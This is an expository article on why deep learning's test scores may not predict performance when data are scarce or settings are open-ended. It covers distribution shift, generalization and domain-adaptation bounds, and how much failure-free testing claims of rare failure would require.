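# Reliability of Deep Learning in Data-Poor, Open-Ended Real-World Settings

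## The assumptions behind deep learning, and the settings that strain them

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is used in speech recognition, machine translation and the language models behind chatbots. Hospitals use it to read scans, car companies to steer driverless cars, weather services to forecast storms, and software firms to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. It works best when examples are plentiful and new cases resemble old ones. A hospital facing a new disease has neither advantage, and a mistake there may kill someone. Developers still judge most systems by a test score, but they can use that score to predict performance in use only under assumptions that they cannot check with the same test.

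### Training and the held-out test

A deep network is a stack of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and outputs an answer, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Adjustable numbers called parameters set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training starts from labelled examples, such as pictures of handwritten digits paired with the correct digits. The program computes an answer for each picture, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would lower the loss. It then makes those changes and repeats the process. The 2012 image classifier that revived the field had 60 million parameters and was trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories (Marcus, 2018, *Deep Learning*).

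Training on n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) looks for a function f with a small average loss, (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). But users want a small expected loss, E[l(f(x), y)], over the whole population of cases, which nobody can compute without having the whole population. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, explains that practitioners therefore lower the average loss in the hope of lowering the expected loss too.

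A network can fit the quirks of its training examples and do badly on anything else. To catch this, developers set part of the data aside before training and score the finished model on it, which is called a held-out test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning relies. The test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because once a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the test data. In competitions, the public score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same, according to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015).

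### What turns a score into a forecast

Even a test set kept out of model development contains only data that has already been collected. Google's *Overfitting*, a lesson in the company's public course, lists three conditions under which test results can predict performance on new cases. Cases must be independent, so that one does not influence another. The process that produces them must be stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. The training data, the test data and the cases met in use must also be statistically similar. Statisticians combine these conditions in the i.i.d. assumption, which is that every case is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Strictly, stationarity and similarity are both parts of "the same distribution", but the distinction is useful because a model can fail when data at a new hospital differ from its training data, or when data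 at the original hospital change over the years.

The assumption that all cases are drawn independently from the same distribution holds for a loaded die as well as a fair one, provided that nobody swaps the die between throws. When the assumption holds, the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will face later. The test score then differs from later performance only by chance, and formal bounds describe how fast that difference tends to shrink as the sample grows.

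Ordinary business applications break all three conditions. Google's *Peril of Overfitting*, an older version of the same lesson, gives the example of a program that chooses advertisements partly by what a user has already seen, which makes the cases dependent. In the current version, a streaming service wants to predict the hits of the next three years from ten years of viewing. Even hundreds of millions of examples don't solve the problem that tastes change. The current version also describes a model that tells rail passengers when to buy a ticket. The model scores well on its test but sometimes gives terrible advice in use, because passengers who follow the advice fill the seats and push up the price. Even careful work with the old data could not have revealed this effect, because the data came from before the model was in use.

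Variation does harm only when the data doesn't cover it. Google also describes a model that predicts walking times from a year of weather data in a city with strong seasons. The model can work well if every season appears in both the training and the test data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Dive into Deep Learning* classifies shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

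In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. For example, a model is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still looks the same. Influenza causes the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more patients have it in January. In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system that is right in one state is wrong in another.

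No method can handle every shift. Suppose that from tomorrow the word "cat" meant dog and the word "dog" meant cat. Nothing in the pictures would reveal the change, and a previously accurate classifier would label every cat and dog wrongly. Any guarantee about performance after a shift therefore depends on an assumption about what can change. If only the mix of inputs changes, developers can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new mix. This fails for kinds of cases that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because the required weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to.

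The way people gather data can also introduce hidden shifts. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy older men, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. A held-out test drawn from the same samples would also have produced a near-perfect score.

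Small changes in conditions can also make a learned system perform much worse. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that a drone under a learned controller beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but that human champions won easily after the organisers altered the track slightly.

### Data-poor and open-ended settings

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A company has a model that reads medical scans, and it tests the model on 10,000 scans that were not in the training data. The scans come from 500 patients at one hospital, about 20 scans per patient.

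A setting is data-poor when it has few independent examples of the cases that matter to the question being asked, even if it has many records overall. The simplest case is a shortage of records. In the first weeks of an epidemic, for example, a hospital may have a few dozen scans of the new disease and no way to get more.

The invented hospital has a different problem, because its many records come from few sources. Twenty scans of one patient show the same body and illness, and probably come from the same machine, so the twentieth adds little information to the first nineteen. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent cases collected. If the patients are independent of one another, the effective sample size here is between 500 and 10,000, depending on how alike each patient's scans are. For estimating how the model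 would perform at other hospitals, the sample size is one hospital. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same point about software tests, where dependence can make 2,000 observations far less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

A large, varied dataset can also contain almost no examples of rare, life-threatening cases. A dangerous condition that affects one patient in a hundred would appear in about five of the 500 patients, who would account for some 100 scans. Training tends to make this problem worse because, as the National Academies point out, statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. The same model will therefore have a higher error rate at a hospital where the rare condition is common, even if the disease itself is no different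 there.

Collecting more data helps with all of these in principle, but it helps much less in an open-ended setting, where nobody can list the possible inputs in advance and new kinds keep appearing. Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) illustrates this with a project to judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and an image classifier of the kind used before deep learning reached about 90% accuracy. But the world has around 76,000 species of freshwater insect, about 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net dragged through a stream also picks up leaves and rubbish. The classifier would assign anything it was shown, even a leaf, to one of the 54 groups, and more specimens from those groups would not have solved this problem. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable without some way of handling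 unfamiliar inputs, which is a separate research problem.

Engineers usually try to limit these problems by fixing an operational domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. The National Academies warn that such a domain is still open-ended, because new kinds of vehicles and objects appear on sunny motorways too.

For AI agents, the possible actions matter as well as the possible inputs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes settings by what an action can affect. An operator can reset a simulated landscape, even one with endless scenery, but one short command to a live bank or hospital system may affect real people.

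### Reliability and average accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions and for a stated period or number of uses. If the test cases match those in use, accuracy gives the chance of success on the next case, which is enough for some purposes. But when users need many cases in a row to be correct, reliability can be much lower than accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

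Reliability also depends on who is using the system. Zhao starts from the operational profile, which lists the demands a user makes and the probability of each. In the simplest case, the chance of failure on the next demand is the sum of the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. Two people running the same program can therefore have different failure rates, if one of them makes those demands more often. The number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. In an old study of IBM software that Zhao cites, about a third of the known faults were of a kind that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

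A benchmark (a standard public test) can underestimate or overestimate how well a model will work in practice. Many benchmarks consist of deliberately hard tasks, so a model that scores poorly may still work well in everyday use. A good score can also hide a failure on the one task that a particular user needs.

An average also leaves out the pattern and severity of failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that always fails on the same known tasks with one that fails equally often but at random. The two have the same accuracy, but a user can plan around the first agent's failures. Accuracy also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one error each. The paper therefore measures four other things: whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, whether it withstands small changes in conditions, whether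 its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Harm is hard to estimate from a small test because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

If the model at the invented hospital missed the dangerous condition in all of those 100 or so scans but read every other scan correctly, its average accuracy would still be 99%.

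### The dispute over open worlds

For most of deep learning's recent history, researchers have disputed whether it can cope with open-ended settings at all. Marcus argued in 2018 that it suits problems with a limited set of categories, ample data and a test set that closely resembles the training set. He expected it to do worse where the space of examples is "broad and filled with novelty", and where the rules keep changing, as they do in politics and economics. He drew on a small experiment from 1997, in which he trained networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers. The networks handled other even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. Marcus concluded that networks in general interpolate among their training examples and cannot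 extrapolate beyond them.

Dietterich raised a similar worry from an engineering perspective in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his presidential address to the main American society for AI research. He distinguished known unknowns, which a system can reason about, from unknown unknowns, which its model of the world leaves out. He gave two reasons why no model will ever be complete. First, nobody can list everything that must hold for an action to succeed. Starting a car, for example, requires fuel, a charged battery, and no potato in the tail pipe. Second, a model of everything would be so complex that no training set would be large enough to learn it accurately, because error increases with a model's complexity and decreases only with more data. Dietterich concluded that AI was not yet robust enough for uses that put lives at risk.

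The reply is to broaden the data. Adding odd numbers to the training set, for example, removes the 1997 failure. Developers of foundation models, large networks trained on very wide collections of text and images, do this on the largest scale they can, expecting that ever fewer cases will be unfamiliar. This has worked better than Marcus expected. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried it on questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now do both routinely. Dietterich's view also shifted. In 2024 he called the improvement in what networks can represent revolutionary, and drew the world that such a model covers as nearly identical to the world its designers know. He added that what the model has learned may still be unreliable, and that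 further possibilities lie outside both worlds.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task can be new to the user and still closely resemble something in the training data, in which case success shows the model's breadth rather than an ability to extrapolate. The distinction makes little practical difference to many users, because their tasks resemble the training data. It matters for tasks that don't, and the National Academies see no guarantee that diverse data will contain every way in which a new object can differ from old ones.

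Both sides can agree that broad training reduces the share of unfamiliar cases. The open questions are how small that share gets and whether the worst mistakes are concentrated in it. If broader data cut the share from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a system that handles a million cases a day would still receive 100 unfamiliar ones daily.

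## What theory guarantees when the assumptions hold and when they fail

When test cases and later cases are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a mathematical guarantee on how far off a held-out test can be. It applies to any model, however large. If the cases depend on one another, the guarantee weakens by an amount that statisticians can estimate. If the new cases differ from the old ones, the guarantee no longer holds, and restoring it requires either an assumption about the difference or labels for new cases.

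### The guarantee for a held-out test

Take a finished model that gets a share p of all cases in the population wrong. Nobody knows p. On each independent test case the model errs with probability p, just as a biased coin lands heads with some fixed probability, so the test error is the share of heads in n throws. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far that share is likely to stray. The probability that the test error differs from p by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

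ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within a margin of the test error, and the size of that margin depends on δ and the number of test cases. For δ = 0.05, the margin is ±4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and ±1.4 points with 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the result without mentioning the set of functions from which the model came. Once a model is fixed, its errors on the test cases behave like flips of a coin with an unknown bias, whether it has one parameter or 60 million. Training searches a huge number of functions for one that fits the training examples, and some will fit by luck. Size therefore affects how far the training error can be trusted, but not the test error,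 because the test cases played no part in that search.

If the test cases are also used to choose the model, the margin grows. Suppose a team fixes 1,000 models in advance, scores them all on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best. The margin must now hold for all 1,000 models at once, so the team replaces δ with δ/1,000, which widens the margin only from ±4.3 to ±7.3 points. It can widen much more when developers use each score to design the next model. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that such reuse doesn't always invalidate a test but can require a much larger sample.

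Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary. In one of Langford's examples, a rain forecast is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, the inequality puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts it between 30% and 47%. The exact method improves on Hoeffding's inequality most when errors are very rare.

The guarantee concerns how accurately a model's error rate is measured, so it holds for a model with a 50% error rate as well as for a good one. It also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" in his framework. He considers this assumption reasonable for the weather on well-separated days, but not exactly true even there.

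### When cases depend on one another

The company with the scan-reading model has 10,000 test scans, 20 from each of 500 patients. If the model misreads one scan of a patient with unusual anatomy, it will probably misread others from that patient. If each patient has m scans, and the model's errors on any two of them have correlation ρ, then each error is correlated with m − 1 others. This makes the variance of the average error 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent scans. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

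With clusters of m = 20 examples and a within-cluster correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. This reduces 10,000 examples to an effective sample size of about 950, which widens the margin from Hoeffding's inequality from ±1.4 to ±4.4 points. The wider margin is an approximation because the design effect corrects the variance, whereas Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of large deviations and requires independence.

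A stricter method, which needs no estimate of ρ, is to average the errors within each patient and treat the 500 averages as the data. If the patients are independent, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, because it covers any independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the margin is ±6.1 points. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which evaluates whether language models refer people to professional help after they disclose mental health problems, uses a similar method. Its prompts include five rephrasings of each questionnaire item, so it averages the results within 42 symptom groups and bases its statistical tests on those averages. This is deliberately conservative, since it treats all prompts about one symptom as perfectly correlated.

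The same method gives a margin of ±61 points for the dangerous condition, which only five of the 500 patients have. For comparisons across hospitals, the only data point is the average from one hospital, so n = 1 and the margin is ±136 points. An error rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so the test guarantees nothing about other hospitals.

Weak correlations matter too if the groups are large. The protocol of a European diabetes study, *Social support systems as determinants of self-management and quality of life*, assumes a correlation of only 0.03 among patients from the same area. With 100 patients per area, the design effect is 3.97, so the 1,800 patients provide about as much information as 450 independent patients.

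Researchers who test language models often ignore the dependence between related questions. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that some published confidence intervals for them are probably too narrow. It recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence within each group from the data but need a fair number of groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the corrected intervals were also unreliable in simulations of small tests with grouped questions, and it advises against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

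Theorists can also create groups in records collected over time, which have no natural groups. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds on a 1994 method that cuts a long sequence into blocks, far enough apart to be nearly independent, and uses the number of effective blocks as the sample size. The paper applies this method to processes that switch at random between regimes, and computes the effective sample size from the switching probabilities. For example, suppose the weather alternates between a wet and a dry regime, with a 1% chance of switching each day. Ten years of daily records then contain about 37 switches, and are worth only about 37 independent days for estimating the share of wet days. *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) handles more irregular dependence with a graph that links any two cases that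 may influence each other. Bounds of this type still tighten as data accumulate, provided that each case has few links.

All these corrections assume that the process stays the same. No correction for dependence can account for a third kind of weather that has never occurred in the records.

### When the mix of cases changes

Even the mildest failure of similarity can change what a result means. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of the patients who have a disease and clears 90% of those who don't. If 20% of patients at a specialist clinic have the disease, then among 1,000 patients the test flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy. So 180 of the 260 flagged patients have the disease, a positive predictive value of 69%.

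In a general screening programme, only 1% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, the test now flags nine of the ten who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy. The positive predictive value is 9 out of 108, or 8%.

The same test is 90% accurate in both places, but a doctor who treats every flagged patient would be right about two times in three at the clinic and only one time in twelve in the screening programme.

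This is pure label shift, and a developer who knows the new prevalence can do the calculation in advance and raise the threshold for flagging a patient. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over, and they may not. Screening finds disease at an earlier stage, when the signs on a scan are fainter, so the model may miss more cases.

### A bound on error in a new setting

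Computer scientists have also looked for a guarantee that covers more general shifts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a developer with labelled data from one setting, the source, and only unlabelled data from another, the target. The company might have scans with diagnoses from its first hospital, and scans without diagnoses from a second. Leaving out a correction for sample size, the bound is:

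target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Here d is a divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of scans differ in ways that affect models of the kind in use. Any two models that the training method could have produced disagree with each other at some rate at each hospital, and ½d is the largest possible gap between the two hospitals' rates over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single one of these models achieves.

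The proof compares the company's model, h, with the best joint model, h*. Whenever h is wrong about a scan at the second hospital, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the models' disagreement rate at the second hospital. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than the disagreement rate at the first hospital. The models can disagree on a scan only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate at the first hospital is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors. If the source error is 5%, ½d is 10 points and λ is 4 points, the target error is at most 19%.

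A developer can estimate d without diagnoses from the second hospital by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' scans apart. If the best such classifier does little better than guessing, d is small, but if it is always right, ½d is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. This is a risk with deep networks, which can often identify a hospital from traces of its scanner that are unrelated to disease.

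The correction for sample size also depends on model size, through the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that the available models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled scans from each hospital, the correction is 68 percentage points. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the formula is useful mainly for identifying what can go wrong.

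The λ term raises a more basic problem. Suppose the second hospital's scans look exactly like the first's, but its doctors use a stricter definition of the disease. The divergence is zero, yet the model is wrong about every patient on whom the definitions differ, and these errors can't be detected from unlabelled scans. Since λ includes the errors of h* at the second hospital, estimating it requires labelled scans from there or an assumption that replaces them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) found a term like this in most of the bounds it reviewed, and said that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled target data.

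*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to derive a version of the bound without λ, but that version replaces λ with the error that one setting's correct labelling would make in the other. As with λ, nobody can compute this error without labels from both settings.

One popular approach trains a network to convert scans into internal features that reveal as little as possible about which hospital a scan came from. This reduces the divergence between the source and target features, but the model can still fail on the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a constructed example where this happens even though the features match and the source error is low. More generally, making two sets of inputs look alike cannot create labels where the source has no information (*From Approximation to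 Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory).

The newest bounds are designed to be easier to compute. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that earlier bounds become loose and impossible to estimate when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. They redefine covariate and concept shift to cover this case, and provide an algorithm that estimates the shifts and the resulting bound from samples. This helps developers who have labels from both settings, but it can't help those who have none from the target, because the example of the stricter definition applies to every method.

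### What the impossibility theorems show

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm, however clever, can in general get more out of the unlabelled target data. They examined three assumptions that researchers use to justify moving a model to a new setting: the inputs look similar in both settings (small d), some available model does well in both (small λ), and each input has the same correct answer in both (covariate shift). The first two together are enough to justify the move, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

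A model can fail on the target even when the covariate shift assumption holds and the divergence between source and target is tiny. One construction that shows this resembles Marcus's experiment, in which networks trained on even numbers failed on odd ones. The source cases sit at the odd positions of a very fine grid and are all labeled 0, while the target cases sit at the even positions and are all labeled 1. The covariate shift assumption holds because no input appears in both settings, so none can have two different labels. The divergence is tiny because the two sets of points interleave and simple models can't separate them. But a simple model that fits the source will answer 0 almost everywhere, so it will be wrong about almost every target case.

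The proof compares two possible worlds, one where the target labels are all 1 and one where they are all 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both, so an algorithm cannot distinguish the two worlds, however large the samples are. Whatever model it returns, the error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so the error is 50% or more in at least one of them.

The paper also examines reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, in which training gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In one example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The models answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, so the best cut-off on the source is 0.7. All the target cases lie above 0.9. If the correct answer there is still 1, the original model gets every target case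 wrong, and reweighting moves the cut-off and corrects them all. But if the correct answer in the target has changed to 0, the original model is right every time and reweighting makes it wrong every time. The developer has the same data in both situations, so cannot tell from the data whether reweighting will help or harm.

The paper states that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines, so its theorems don't show that models usually fail in new settings. They prove that success must come from some further similarity between the two settings, and that unlabelled data alone cannot confirm that the similarity exists. Unlabelled data can still help. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which they provably reduce the number of labelled examples required, although the total sample required still grows without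 limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

The theorems also apply only to developers who have no labels from the target. With 200 independent labelled cases from the second hospital, the company could ignore the divergence and λ and use those cases as a new held-out test. Hoeffding's inequality would then give the error at that hospital to within ±9.6 points. For a single hospital with a common disease, a few hundred diagnoses are more useful than any of these bounds. Such diagnoses are hard to get when the disease is rare or new.

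### No free lunch

A better-known impossibility result seems to threaten learning even without a shift. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the previous days, whether it will be tasty. Across the eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, any prediction method makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time, including the method of predicting the opposite of whatever has happened so far.

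The same holds for classifiers judged on inputs outside their training data. If all labellings of those inputs are equally likely, every learning method has an average error of 50%. Some readers have concluded from this that no method is better than any other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion, because giving every labelling the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The past would then carry no information about the future. The theorem still establishes that data alone never determine a prediction. Every method needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and succeeds to the extent that this preference suits the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula, in which performance depends on how well a method's assumptions match the problems that actually occur.

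The theorem is also consistent with the guarantee for held-out tests. If labels were random, the best model would score about 50% on a held-out test, and that score would correctly reflect its accuracy on new data.

### Worst cases and real shifts

All these impossibility results depend on invented worlds, and critics can fairly object that the real world is nothing like them. Patients in a real hospital, for example, do not alternate between healthy and ill along a fine grid. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection precise. It measures the structure in a dataset by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Almost all randomly labelled datasets have no short program, but the paper shows that real ones do, by using trained networks to compress the labels. Networks also seem to prefer simple patterns.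 The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short formulas, and even untrained language models showed some of this preference. Networks designed for images also learned from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that the researchers had rearranged into pictures.

This is a good answer to the pessimistic reading of no free lunch, and it helps to explain why one type of network works on so many problems. It is a weaker answer to the problem of distribution shift, and Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a method cannot learn and failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simple patterns helps a model in a new setting only if the simple pattern in the old data still holds there. In the blood-test project that took its healthy samples from students, age was a simple and almost perfect guide to disease, so a learner with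 a strong preference for simplicity would probably have used it.

The argument from two possible worlds applies beyond the strange grid, whenever two explanations fit the available data equally well but disagree about new cases. In the blood-test data, "the test detects the disease" and "the test detects age" are two such explanations. More samples from patients and students would not show which is right, but a few from healthy older men would.

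So real structure can justify confidence in a new setting, but somebody has to say what the structure is and why it should persist. The impossibility paper calls for assumptions that an expert in the field can judge, and recent papers differ in how well they provide them. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares ordinary training with two methods designed to withstand shifts. Its error bounds assume, among other things, that a small change in a case can change the model's loss only by a limited amount. A doctor cannot judge whether this is true of a network with millions of parameters. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) considers worst-case bounds intractable without strong assumptions about what developers can observe, and focuses on shifts caused by how patients enter the training data. This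 problem is narrower, but a doctor may well know which patients a hospital tends to refer or turn away.

A simple bound on average error requires no theory of how the data is structured. If a share q of the cases in use are of a new kind, and the model performs on the rest as it did in its test, its average error rate can rise by at most q. If broad training reduces q to one in 10,000, the average can rise by no more than 0.01 percentage points, which supports the developers who expect broad data to solve most of the problem. But the error rate on the new cases themselves can be anything from 0 to 100%, and a developer can narrow that range only with labelled examples of those cases or a defensible assumption about them.

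## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

A developer who wants to claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. To claim less than one failure in a billion hours, the developer needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Both figures assume that every case is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and they usually grow when that assumption fails. Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before cars used deep networks, and they developed many of the remedies that people now propose for AI.

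### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule of three to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations with no deaths cannot rule out a death rate of 1%.

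Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses with 95% confidence requires n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995 uses without a failure. For the same number of uses, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±2.5 percentage points, which is 25 times the claimed rate. The margin is this wide because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the bound from a failure-free record shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

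The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the claim is true. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the claimed rate, still has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 uses without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740 uses.

The company with the scan-reading model has only five test patients with the dangerous condition. Even if the model had caught all five, the exact formula would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 45%. To show that the model misses fewer than one in 100, the company would need 299 patients with the condition and no misses. Since one patient in 100 has the condition, the company would have to collect scans from about 30,000 patients.

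### One failure in a billion hours

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years. Civil aviation has set this target for critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

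Running many copies at once does not shorten testing enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Such systems cost so much that a test can rarely include more than ten copies.

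Finding and repairing faults doesn't close the gap either. In an experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, the first six repairs cut one program's failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. At that rate of improvement, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less.

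Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean run allows an observer to expect next. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Take an observer who at first considers every value of λ equally plausible, and who then sees t₀ hours without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's beliefs about λ now follow the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance over these beliefs gives:

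P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. To conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, an observer must either watch it do so for a billion hours or have strong reasons for confidence before the test starts.

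### The miles a driverless car would need

The best-known application of this arithmetic to AI is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A fleet of 2,500 could do it in six months, but the test would put other people on those roads at risk.

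Showing an improvement on human drivers takes far more driving. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the car's, the number of miles is:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The two numbers in the numerator correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take many more miles to prove. An improvement of 20% takes 11 billion miles, and one of 5% takes 215 billion.

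| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The fatality rate of human driving also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now.

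*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's calculation and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula for a clean record. It matters little for a 20% improvement, because the test would include dozens of deaths, but it matters more for a 50% improvement, which would count as proven under the Gaussian formula after only a handful of deaths.

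### Clusters, new conditions and updates

All these figures describe the best case, in which neither the system nor its surroundings change. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends such calculations on the grounds that if a developer has too little evidence for a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

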